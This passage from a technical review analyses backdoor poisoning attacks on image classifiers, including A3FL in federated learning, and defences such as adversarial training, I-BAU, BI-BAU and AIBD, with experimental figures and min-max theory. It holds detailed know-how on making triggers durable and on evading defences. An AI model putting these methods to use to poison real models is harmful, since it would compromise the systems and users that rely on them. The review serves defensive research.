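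SAPA's weight change is closer to a min-max problem, but it can point in a direction that training would never take. A3FL's direction is more plausible because it comes from real images and true labels. However, A3FL still does not simulate the honest clients, who train on images without the trigger and do not know it exists.

### Success with few compromised clients

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, and the server chose ten at random in each round. The shared model was a ResNet-18. They attacked between rounds 1,900 and 2,000, when the model was already well trained. Compromised clients added a 5 × 5 pixel trigger to a quarter of their images.

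On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a success rate of 99.75% with a single compromised client, even against norm clipping, a defence that shrinks large updates. The best of the four earlier attacks in the comparison reached 13.9%. The server selects a given client in about one round in ten, so this client would have sent roughly ten poisoned updates during the 100 rounds. The attack lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.28 percentage points across all the defences for which Zhang and colleagues report it.

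All the attacks had lower success rates than in the main experiment when they began in the first round with only one or two compromised clients. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model changes a great deal early in training and so loses a backdoor easily. With five compromised clients, A3FL still led the other attacks by at least 62.4 points under norm clipping.

A3FL's success rate under norm clipping also fell when the proportions of the classes differed greatly between clients, though it remained above 60%. In this situation, a compromised client designs the trigger on images that represent the whole dataset poorly.

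### Durability after the attack

The researchers also let training continue for 1,000 rounds after the compromised clients stopped sending poisoned updates. With five compromised clients and norm clipping, A3FL still succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images after those rounds, while the success rates of the other attacks soon fell below 50%. With Robust Learning Rate, a defence that reverses the update of parameters on which the clients disagree, A3FL's success rate ended at 62.37%, and those of the other attacks fell below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds.

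To measure how much the simulated unlearning contributed, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack without it, using plain averaging and 20 compromised clients.

| Version of A3FL | End of attack | 500 rounds later | 1,000 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without simulated unlearning | 100.0% | 93.35% | 69.01% |
| With simulated unlearning | 100.0% | 97.66% | 84.65% |

The text of the paper gives the last figure as 86.65%, but the 15.64-point gap it reports matches the table. The simulated unlearning clearly slows the loss of the backdoor in this test. Even without it, the trigger still worked on more than two thirds of images after 1,000 rounds. The attacker also controlled 20 of the 100 clients, which is a large share, and the experiment does not show how much simulated unlearning adds to durability when the attacker controls only one or two.

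### What the simulated unlearning contributes

The step had almost no effect on success during the attack. Zhang and colleagues varied λ₀ from 0, which switches off the influence of θ', to 1. Under norm clipping, the highest and lowest success rates differed by only 0.5 points, and they conclude that the attack is insensitive to λ₀. The result also means that A3FL's large lead over earlier attacks under norm clipping must come mainly from other parts of the method.

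A3FL's success and durability could come partly from optimising the trigger on the shared model. That model contains no backdoor when the attack begins, so a patch that causes it to predict the target class is an adversarial example that works on many images. Such a patch could fool the model without any poisoned updates. Huynh and colleagues tested COMBAT's trigger on an unpoisoned model, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so with A3FL's.

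The poison appears to matter, judging by an experiment with Krum, a defence that uses only the update most similar to the others. Krum selected a compromised client only twice during A3FL's attack, but the success rate rose quickly to 100% once it had. If the patch alone had been responsible, the selection should have made little difference. F3BA's success rate reached about 80% after Krum selected a compromised client, but soon dropped. Testing the patch on a shared model that never received poison would show directly how much the patch and the poison each contribute.

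### Defences against A3FL

Several defences that restrict the attacker also make the shared model much less accurate. Plain averaging gave 92.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, while Krum gave 84.56%. Median, which takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each parameter, gave 65.59%, and Bulyan, which discards outlying clients before taking medians, gave 39.57%. A3FL was the only attack in the comparison that exceeded 80% success against Median.

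CRFL clips updates, adds random noise to them and combines the outputs of several noisy copies of the model by voting. It was more effective when few clients were compromised. Against CRFL, F3BA needed ten compromised clients to match A3FL. More noise strengthened the defence, but a tenfold increase lowered clean accuracy from 90.25% to 67.33%, and A3FL could still reach a high success rate with more compromised clients.

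Later attackers have also simulated unlearning while designing a trigger, in one case for the opposite purpose. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for a trigger that works after poisoning but stops working after unlearning, so that the attacker can remove the evidence.

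## Adversarial training as a defence against poisoned data

A victim who suspects that the training data is poisoned can train on adversarially perturbed versions of the images, as Mądry and colleagues did with clean data, or simulate a poisoning attack during training. Someone who has only the finished model can solve a related min-max problem to remove its backdoor.

### Undoing small perturbations

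Ordinary adversarial training protects against poison that is small and correctly labelled. The inner step can cancel any change no larger than the victim's perturbation limit, which is why Fu and colleagues' protective noise needs a larger limit than the victim's. When the poison is within the victim's limit, the training loss is an upper bound on the loss on the clean images, so lowering it also protects clean accuracy. This helps against availability attacks, but much less against a backdoor with false labels. If the attacker labels a triggered frog "truck", the inner step can at best restore a clean frog that is still labelled "truck".

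### Why a visible trigger survives

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on patterns that small changes can destroy. A patch like the one in BadNets can change a pixel from 0 to 255, so perturbations of up to 8, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, can neither erase nor imitate it. Because the patch also reliably predicts the target class in the poisoned data, the model can lower its worst-case loss by depending on it.

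*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) describes a 2020 study in which Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to adversarial examples but raised the success rate of backdoor attacks. It also helped the defender, because Neural Cleanse could easily reconstruct even a complex trigger from an adversarially trained network, but not from an ordinarily trained one.

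Later work by Gao and colleagues, which Zhao and Wressnegger also summarise, links the result to the trigger's visibility. The more visible the trigger, the better the backdoor resists adversarial perturbation. Gao and colleagues suppressed both patches and faint whole-image triggers by combining PGD with spatial distortions of the image, but training required much more computation.

Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training began to weaken Blended and WaNet, which alter the whole image, at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and suppressed them at 8/255. BadNets and Trojan, which use fixed patches, survived training at 8/255, and the triggered images could become harder to perturb than after ordinary training. Adversarial training worked against patches only when the poisoning ratio was low.

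The upper bound on the clean loss cannot explain why adversarial training works against Blended and WaNet, since both attacks use false labels. More likely, the inner step disrupts a faint trigger in the training images, so the model cannot use it to predict the label.

These experiments did not include LPS, COMBAT or A3FL. LPS with a BadNets patch might still work after adversarial training because the patch is visible, but LPS is most useful at low poisoning ratios, where adversarial training was more effective. COMBAT's trigger is faint, so adversarial training is more likely to work against it.

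### Separating poisoned images by perturbing them

The difference between patches and faint triggers can also help a defender find the poison. Zhao and Wressnegger's defence, A-ABL, has three steps:

1. The defender trains an ordinary model on all the data.
2. The defender tries to change the model's prediction for each training image with a small perturbation, and removes the images whose prediction does not change.
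3. The defender trains a new model adversarially on the remaining images.

Step two removes most images with a strong patch, along with some clean images that are unusually robust. Faint triggers remain, but adversarial training can suppress them. A perturbation limit of 2/255 and five gradient steps were enough to separate the patches. The method needs no clean data, and the final model also resists adversarial examples.

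In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the number of PGD steps instead of a fixed limit. They attacked six backdoored ResNet-18 models, each trained on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Changing a model's prediction took more steps for triggered images than for clean ones. When the prediction for a triggered image changed, it changed to the true label in at least 40% of cases, presumably because the perturbation had disabled the trigger and the model then classified the image by its content.

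Their defence, AIBD, ranks the training images by the number of steps, adjusted for the size of the loss gradient. It treats the highest-ranked 20% as poisoned, gives them the labels that PGD produced, and retrains the model. It then lowers this share by two percentage points at a time until clean accuracy, which the defender can measure without knowing the trigger, stops improving. On CIFAR-10, AIBD found 98.35% of the poisoned images, averaged over five attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. Over all six attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.73% to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%.

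Zhao and Wressnegger found that WaNet's triggered images are about as easy to perturb as clean ones, whereas Yin and colleagues found them much harder to perturb. Yin and colleagues trained without random flips and crops because these weaken backdoors, so their WaNet backdoor may have been stronger. If so, AIBD could do worse under a victim's usual training procedure.

AIBD was also less effective when only 1% of the data was poisoned, and LPS and COMBAT can succeed at much lower ratios. AIBD's relabelling step suits only false labels, because in a clean-label attack the label is already correct and any new label from PGD is wrong. The new label may still break the link between trigger and target class, since random new labels also reduced the average attack success rate to 1.26% in Yin and colleagues' tests.

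### Robust training as a test for poison

In theory, adversarial training can reveal that a dataset contains a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study two-class classifiers. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling normal data correctly. In their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity is above zero for sets of triggered inputs.

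The test uses the robust loss, the share of training examples for which at least one allowed trigger makes the classifier's prediction differ from the given label. Suppose the classes are frogs and trucks, and 5% of the training examples are frogs with a patch and the label "truck". If a classifier ignores the patch, its predictions for this 5% don't match their labels. If it learns to predict "truck" whenever the patch is present, it fits the poisoned examples, but every clean frog counts as an error in the robust loss because adding the patch would change the prediction to "truck". As long as clean frogs outnumber poisoned ones, the robust loss cannot fall much below 5%.

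Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, a learner can therefore either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The proof requires several assumptions:

- The learner knows the full set of triggers that the attacker might use, and none of them changes an input's true label.
- Some available classifier labels all the clean data correctly.
- The learner can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss.
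- The possible robust losses have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that limits how far results on new data can differ from results on the training set.

When Manoj and Blum added poison to a dataset of handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the amount of poison, and classifiers with a low robust training loss also had a low robust test loss. But they say the theorem does not automatically cover neural networks, because VC dimension does not explain how well networks perform on new data.

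Zhao and Wressnegger's result for patches is consistent with the theorem, because a victim who trains against changes of up to 8/255 has left the patch out of the set of allowed triggers. The test is also harder to apply on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks misclassify many perturbed images even without poison. A defender would have to distinguish the loss caused by poison from the loss that would occur anyway.

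Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, a method for filtering out poison can be used to learn a backdoor-resistant classifier, and vice versa, although the proofs allow different amounts of poison in each direction. Where this holds, a defence that removes no images, such as training against simulated poison, could still be used to find the poisoned ones.

### Training against simulated poison

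A poisoned image harms the model's prediction for a different image, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation affects only the image that contains it. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues therefore replace the inner maximisation with a poisoning attack. Each batch of training data supplies both the poison and the images that the simulated attacker wants the model to misclassify:

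1. The program splits the batch at random into a poison part and a target part.
2. It draws false labels for the images in the target part.
3. It runs a poisoning attack, such as gradient matching, that alters the poison part to push the model towards those false labels.
4. It trains the model on both parts with their true labels.

Write $(x_p,y_p)$ for an image and label from the poison part and $(x_q,y_q)$ for a pair from the target part. The model minimises

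$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_p+\Delta_p),y_p)+\ell(f_\theta(x_q+\Delta_q),y_q)\Big]$$

where the simulated attacker chooses the changes $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_q$ to minimise its own objective. If that objective is the negative of the model's loss, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Gradient matching has a different objective and leaves the target images unaltered, so $\Delta_q$ is zero. For simple backdoors, the program does not optimise anything and adds randomly drawn patches to both parts.

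Geiping and colleagues tested the defence against eight attacks, five of which appear below. In the "transfer" and "fine-tuning" cases, the victim starts from a network trained earlier with the same defence, and the attacker knows that network exactly.

| Attack | Victim's training | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor patches | From scratch | 87.38% | 12.93% |
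| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90.00% | 0.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 75.00% | 0.00% |
| Convex Polytope | Transfer | 90.00% | 40.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.59% | 24.78% |

The zero success rates are uncertain because each comes from only 20 trials. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 about one time in twenty. Against gradient matching, the defence balanced poison resistance and accuracy better than ordinary adversarial training or differentially private training.

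Any change to the victim's training can weaken poison made on a surrogate. To rule out this effect, Geiping and colleagues let the attacker train the surrogate with the same defence and settings wherever possible, and the table reports results for these adaptive attacks. They also had the attacker simulate the defence while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack. The defender still has to choose which attacks to simulate, and protection varies between attacks, with weaker results against Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor.

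### One perturbation for all images

A defender who receives a finished model cannot change how it was trained, but can try to find the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write this as a min-max problem over a small set of clean images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

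In adversarial training, the maximum is inside the sum, so each image has its own perturbation. Here the maximum is outside the sum, so a single δ has to raise the average loss over all the images, as a fixed trigger does. The inner step raises the loss on the true labels because the defender does not know the target class.

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.3. This reduces the margin of an example labelled +1 but increases that of an example labelled −1. Adversarial training perturbs each example separately, so it would give the second example the opposite perturbation and reduce both margins. A shared perturbation cannot do that, so it harms this classifier much less. In a backdoored model, however, one pattern pushes images of nearly all classes towards the target class, and a search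 for a shared perturbation has a good chance of finding a similar pattern.

The limit $C$ also applies to the whole image rather than to each pixel. Zeng and colleagues set it to 10, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 pixel patch in three colours changes 27 values by at most 1 each, which is at most 5.2 by this measure. The inner step can therefore produce a patch that a limit of 8/255 per pixel would exclude.

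For linear models, a proven bound on the error for new triggered inputs suggests that a shared perturbation needs less data than separate perturbations. A comparable bound for separate perturbations contains an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ (about 55 for CIFAR-10), where $d$ is the number of input values.

### The implicit gradient

Zeng and colleagues first considered alternating between finding a shared perturbation with an existing method and training the model on the result. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. They blame the perturbation method, which adds up separate perturbations that may cancel out, and the use of Danskin's theorem with an inexact maximiser. They also say that the theorem requires a convex loss, but its gradient formula does not, so the real difficulty is the inexact maximiser.

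Their algorithm, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), takes into account that the perturbation depends on the model. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss and δ(θ) the perturbation that the inner step returns. By the chain rule, the gradient for the outer step is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}$$

At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, ∂H/∂δ is zero, so the right-hand term vanishes and the result agrees with Danskin's theorem. If the search stops early, the term remains. To estimate dδ/dθ, I-BAU uses the formula that early poisoning attacks used for the trained parameters:

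$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

When H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 1, the perturbation that maximises H is δ = 1, and the gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is also 1. If the inner search stops at δ = 0.8, treating δ as fixed gives a gradient of 0.8. The missing term is (dδ/dθ)(∂H/∂δ) = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and adding it gives the correct value of 1.

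The correction is exact in this example because H is quadratic in δ. For a neural network, the formula for dδ/dθ is valid only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and the correction has no effect there. Zeng and colleagues therefore use it as an approximation and argue that optimisation methods often work despite errors in second derivatives. They prove convergence under the assumption that the inner problem is well-behaved and has a unique solution, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

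One round of I-BAU has three steps:

1. It starts from a zero perturbation and takes several gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images.
2. It approximates the correction with an iterative solver, without writing out the matrix of second derivatives.
3. It adds the correction to the ordinary gradient and updates the model.

### I-BAU's results

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 models with 20% poisoned training data, giving the defender 5,000 clean images. The table shows success rates after I-BAU and three other defences. "Smooth" is a trigger designed to leave few traces in the image's frequencies.

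| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | Neural Attention Distillation | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% | 8.76% | 96.66% | 11.66% | 12.30% |
| Blended | 99.78% | 33.96% | 89.78% | 13.02% | 12.96% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 46.88% | 9.44% | 54.38% | 18.30% |
| Trojan-WM | 99.96% | 6.02% | 99.88% | 0.82% | 3.42% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 85.02% | 82.88% | 66.46% | 2.34% | 10.46% |

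I-BAU was rarely the best defence against any single attack, but it was the only one that worked against every attack without a large loss of accuracy. It lowered clean accuracy from about 85% to between 80.3% and 84.1%, whereas Neural Attention Distillation lowered it to 43% in the worst case. Neural Cleanse failed against the all-to-all attack because it assumes that only a few classes are targets.

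With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still reduced Trojan-WM's success rate to 4.00%, but accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. When the attack used seven triggers for seven classes, I-BAU lowered the average success rate from 98.37% to 12.96%, and accuracy again fell by more than eight points. Against simple single-target attacks, one round of about seven seconds was enough.

The comparison with plain alternation does not show how much the implicit gradient contributes, because I-BAU also finds the shared perturbation differently. A fairer test would keep I-BAU's inner step and remove only the implicit gradient correction.

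### Unlearning as forgetting

Later tests exposed attacks that I-BAU fails to remove. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks that a model learns in sequence. Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of an old skill when a model learns a new one. Researchers usually try to prevent it, but here the defender wants the model to forget only the backdoor.

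Zhu, Wei and colleagues call unlearning complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model trained without poisoned data, on both clean and triggered inputs. They analyse a linear approximation of a neural network, in which the repair should change the parameters in the opposite direction to the backdoor's change and at right angles to the changes made in learning the clean task.

From this they derive the condition that the backdoored model should assign each perturbed image used in the repair to the target class, while a clean model should still give it its true label. COMBAT trains its generator for almost the same goal, with the surrogate in place of the backdoored model and the classifier $h$ as the clean one. I-BAU's inner step only has to raise the loss on the true labels, so it may find a perturbation that would also fool a clean model. Training on that perturbation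 makes the model more robust but need not affect the backdoor.

A defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair instead. The inner step looks for perturbations that activate the backdoor in the original model but let the model under repair still recognise the true content. It also steers the image's internal features in the direction the backdoor appears to use. The outer step trains the model under repair to give these images their true labels, with extra terms that protect the clean task. Since the two steps optimise different functions, the problem is bilevel rather than min-max.

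Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table includes SAU, another unlearning method based on adversarial examples, and the version of BI-BAU that is not given the target class. The averages cover eight attacks.

| Attack | No defence | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.70% | 1.50% | 2.40% | 1.10% |
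| Blended | 100.00% | 46.40% | 8.00% | 0.20% |
| WaNet | 99.90% | 2.80% | 1.82% | 1.20% |
| SIG | 99.44% | 93.62% | 35.22% | 0.51% |
| Narcissus | 99.78% | 99.68% | 10.30% | 2.24% |
| Average success rate | 99.64% | 33.77% | 9.96% | 1.41% |
| Average clean accuracy | 89.91% | 86.78% | 83.82% | 85.60% |

I-BAU barely affected SIG and Narcissus, both clean-label attacks. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the trigger's features and those of the target class. In the LPS experiments, however, I-BAU reduced SIG's success rate to below 8%. The SIG backdoor was much weaker there, and I-BAU also reduced clean accuracy more, so the defence may have altered the model more. Attack success rates under I-BAU are therefore hard to interpret without the loss in clean accuracy and the strength of the original backdoor.

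A repaired model with a low attack success rate can also still contain a backdoor that an attacker can restore. Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned repaired models for a few epochs on data with a few poisoned examples. The average success rate over ten attacks rose from 10.83% to 77.73% for models repaired with SAU, but only from 3.91% to 12.48% for those repaired with BI-BAU. Even after an ideal repair, which trains on the real triggered images with their true labels, it rose to 10.04%. The test did not include I-BAU.

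BI-BAU was less successful on a vision transformer, where it lowered average clean accuracy from 95.17% to 87.11%. Against Blended, accuracy fell to 73.03%.

### Adversarial attacks that miss the backdoor

Repairs based on adversarial examples work only if the examples use the backdoor, and ordinary PGD often finds other ways to fool the model. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 models without specifying a target class. The backdoor's target class was among the least frequent wrong predictions. For a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, only 1.03% of the images were assigned to that class.

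PGD raises the loss on the true label and tends to cross the nearest decision boundary, while the part of feature space that the trigger reaches can be far from most clean images. A model can therefore have a backdoor even if its adversarial examples favour no class. The result contradicts a 2023 study by Mu and colleagues, which, according to Zhao and Wressnegger, found that adversarial examples on backdoored models concentrate in the target class. Mu and colleagues relied on this pattern to repair models by fine-tuning them on correctly labelled adversarial examples. If the pattern does not hold, much of that training only adjusts the boundaries between ordinary classes.

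The finding is less of a problem for AIBD and A-ABL, which perturb the suspect training images. A triggered image already activates the backdoor, so PGD only has to find a perturbation that moves it out of the target class. The consequences for I-BAU are uncertain. I-BAU applies the same perturbation to every image, so it cannot move each one across its own nearest decision boundary. That should make a trigger-like pattern more likely, but Abad and colleagues did not test this.

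Specifying the target class helps PGD reach it. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded on 98.18% of images for BadNets but only 22.34% for Input-Aware, an attack that uses a different trigger for each image. However, PGD can also reach the target class by adding ordinary features of that class, without using the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues therefore estimated a backdoor direction, the average difference between the internal features of triggered and clean images. Moving clean features along this direction raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. In their feature-guided attack, they search for a perturbation that makes the model predict the target class and moves the features in this direction. They call these perturbations alternative triggers because they look different from the original trigger but are meant to activate the same backdoor.

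They then repaired CIFAR-10 models with two existing defences and attacked them again. After Neural Attention Distillation, the original trigger succeeded on 7–10% of images and the feature-guided attack on 63–85%. After BAN, which fine-tunes a model while perturbing its neurons, the ranges were 8–21% and 74–87%. Alternative triggers also often remained effective after the most direct form of backdoor unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on images with the original trigger and their true labels.

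These results show that a low success rate for the original trigger is weak evidence that a model has been fully repaired. They are less conclusive about whether the backdoor survives. The feature-guided attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and its objective favours any change that moves the input towards the target class, as well as movement in the backdoor direction. Perturbations of that size can fool many models that contain no backdoor. In the main experiments, Abad and colleagues tested clean models with the original trigger, which succeeded about as often as chance. Running the feature-guided attack on a clean model with the same limit would be more informative, because it would show how much more often the attack succeeds on the repaired model.

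## What the attacks share with adversarial training and where they differ

Adversarial training, the poisoning attacks that borrow from it, and the defence I-BAU all alternate between two optimisations. The table compares seven methods, including Koh and colleagues' min-max attack with decoys.

| Method | Minimised over | Maximised over | One shared loss? | How the inner problem is solved | Kept at the end |
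|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Model weights | One perturbation per image | Yes | Several PGD steps, approximate | Weights |
| Min-max attack with decoys | Surrogate weights | One poisoned point and its label per step | Yes | Convex solver, once per label | The collected points |
| LPS | Surrogate weights | Poisoning mask | Yes | Ranking, exact | The last mask |
| COMBAT | Surrogate weights and trigger generator | Nothing | No | One gradient step per turn | Generator |
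| SAPA | Changes to the poisoned images | A small change to the surrogate's weights | Yes for these two, but the surrogate trains on another loss | One linear step, approximate | Poisoned images |
| A3FL | Trigger, and weights of a model that unlearns it | Nothing | No | One gradient step on the unlearning model per batch | Trigger |
| I-BAU | Weights of the backdoored model | One perturbation for all images | Yes | Several gradient steps, approximate | Weights |

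COMBAT and A3FL alternate between two optimisation steps, but neither attack has a maximisation step. A3FL still resembles adversarial training in purpose, as does SAPA. A3FL prepares the trigger it keeps, and SAPA the poison, for an unfavourable model, much as adversarial training prepares a model for unfavourable inputs. LPS and the attack with decoys keep the maximiser's choices, which adversarial training discards.

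### Keeping the weights or keeping the mask

Adversarial training keeps the weights and discards the perturbations, so a developer can test the finished model by attacking it directly. If strong attacks fail, it hardly matters how training reached those weights. LPS instead keeps the mask and discards the weights. The attacker knows only that the last mask gives the last surrogate a higher loss than any other allowed mask. The victim will be a different model, trained from scratch on data poisoned using that mask, so the attacker has to train further surrogates to find out whether the trigger works.

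The order of moves also differs. An attacker who makes adversarial examples responds to a finished model, so the maximum over perturbations belongs inside the minimum over weights. In poisoning, the attacker releases the data first and the victim responds by training. A formula that matched this order would put the minimum over weights inside the maximum over masks, but Zhu and colleagues use the same order as adversarial training.

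The order can change the answer. Suppose that there are only two masks and two models that training could produce, with these training losses:

| | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the order that LPS uses, the highest loss is 4 for model 1 and 3 for model 2, so the solution is model 2 with mask A. But if the attacker releases mask A, the victim's training produces model 1, where the loss is only 1. With mask B, the victim's loss is at least 2, so an attacker who moves first and wants a high training loss should choose B.

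Koh and colleagues also swap the order of minimisation and maximisation, but for convex losses, where the swap leaves the value unchanged if the attacker can divide the poison freely between points. The LPS loss is linear in the mask, so the main obstacle to the same result is that the neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

Lu and colleagues measured how much it matters which side moves first in TGDA, their indiscriminate attack. When the attacker moved first, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 2.79 points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a fully connected network and 1.11 for a convolutional one. When the defender moved first, the drops were 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points. These results show that the order can matter more for networks than for a linear model, but they don't test the LPS formula, because TGDA gives the two sides different loss functions.

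### One loss or two

The problem is easier to solve when the attacker and victim share a loss, but the attacker may then be optimising for the wrong goal. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave the attacker in TGDA the victim's training loss instead of the loss on separate validation data. The drop in logistic regression's accuracy shrank from 2.79 points to 0.02, and both networks were slightly more accurate than without poison.

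The result for the networks is less certain than it looks. Both accuracies match those for the basic min-max attack to two decimal places, so Lu and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures instead of running TGDA again. The logistic regression result is new but also inconclusive, because the basic min-max attack uses one shared loss too, and it lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.55 points. The algorithm and the attacker's freedom to change labels evidently also matter.

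### What Danskin's theorem covers

In LPS, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the surrogate's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_m L(\theta,m)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,m^*)$$

Here $m^*$ is the mask with the highest loss, assumed to be unique. The formula justifies training the surrogate on the current mask, but it does not give the trigger's success rate on a victim trained from scratch on $m^*$, which the attacker needs to know.

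Solving the outer problem perfectly would spoil the selection. If the surrogate's worst-case loss fell to almost zero, the surrogate would fit the poison whichever images the attacker chose. All masks would then have nearly the same loss, and their ranking would depend on tiny differences. LPS therefore needs a surrogate that has not finished learning, whereas the goal of adversarial training is the lowest achievable worst-case loss.

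LPS also trains for a whole epoch before it updates the mask. If another mask becomes the worst partway through, the remaining steps no longer follow the gradient of the worst-case loss.

SAPA computes its weight change $v$ in one approximate step. There is a further gap between SAPA and Danskin's theorem because the attacker's loss, $A(\theta^*+v)$, depends on the poisoned images only through the trained weights $\theta^*$. The theorem gives a direction in which the weights should move, and SAPA uses gradient matching to find images that push them that way. We cannot tell from the theorem whether the weights will move in the same direction when a victim starts training from different ones.

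The theorem does not apply to A3FL or COMBAT, because the two sides optimise different losses.

I-BAU keeps the weights, so here the theorem does concern the final model. The difficulty is that the inner search is inexact, and I-BAU adds a correction for this.

For convex losses, Steinhardt and colleagues proved a guarantee about the poison itself in the basic version of the attack with decoys. But the guarantee concerns the training loss, which can be high even when the poison doesn't harm the model.

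### Cycling

Alternating gradient steps may never settle. If one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. With a step size of 1, the minimiser subtracts $y$ from $x$, and the maximiser then adds the new $x$ to $y$. Starting from (1, 0), the players move through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then return to (1, 0) and repeat the cycle forever. If both move at once from (1, 0), each using the other's old value, they spiral outwards through (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−4, 0). Smaller steps slow both patterns but do not remove them.

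This case is easy because the function is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. The average of the six points is the equilibrium, (0, 0), and averaging works for convex-concave problems in general. With a neural network on one side, neither the last point nor the average is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

Convergence can still be proved for some harder problems. Lin, Jin and Jordan showed in 2020 that gradient descent ascent approaches a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat if the minimiser moves slowly enough and the inner problem is strongly concave, and so has a single well-defined peak. The LPS loss is linear in the mask, so it is not strongly concave. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that when neither side is convex or concave and constraints link the two players' choices, finding even an approximate local solution can take an exponential number of gradient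 evaluations. This worst-case result does not rule out good results on a particular dataset.

The two masks above would make LPS cycle if each round of training ran to completion. The worst mask for model 1 is B, and training on B produces model 2. The worst mask for model 2 is A, and training on A produces model 1 again. The attacker would end up with A or B depending on whether the number of rounds was odd or even.

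The attack with decoys retains poison from every round after the burn-in, which offers some protection against cycling. In the example, taking half the poison from each mask gives a loss of 2.5 on either model, more than A or B alone can guarantee. Zhu and colleagues found that success rates were stable between 10 and 20 rounds, so cycling may do little harm in practice. But the mask may not have settled even when the success rate had, since different masks may work equally well.

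Joint minimisation avoids the problem in LIRA because the classifier and the generator can lower the same function, so every sufficiently small step by either one reduces it. This argument does not extend to COMBAT, whose two losses differ.

### How many steps each side should take

Lu and colleagues varied how many steps each side takes per round in TGDA. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy on handwritten digits, in percentage points.

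| Attacker's steps | Surrogate's steps | Logistic regression | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

The attack has almost no effect when the surrogate never trains on the poison. This is clearer evidence for alternating than the COMBAT experiments provide, because only the number of steps changes. Extra steps made the attack stronger than one step on each side in every case, but 20 steps on both sides helped less than 20 on one side alone. The most damaging setting needed ten times as much computation as the default of one attacker step and 20 surrogate steps.

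Resetting TGDA's surrogate to its clean weights before each update reduced the damage to the fully connected network from 1.50 to 1.27 points, and to the convolutional one from 1.11 to 0.80. LPS keeps training the same surrogate from round to round, whereas FUS starts a new one each time. The TGDA result gives some support to the LPS approach, although TGDA and LPS have different goals.

### How much depends on the test

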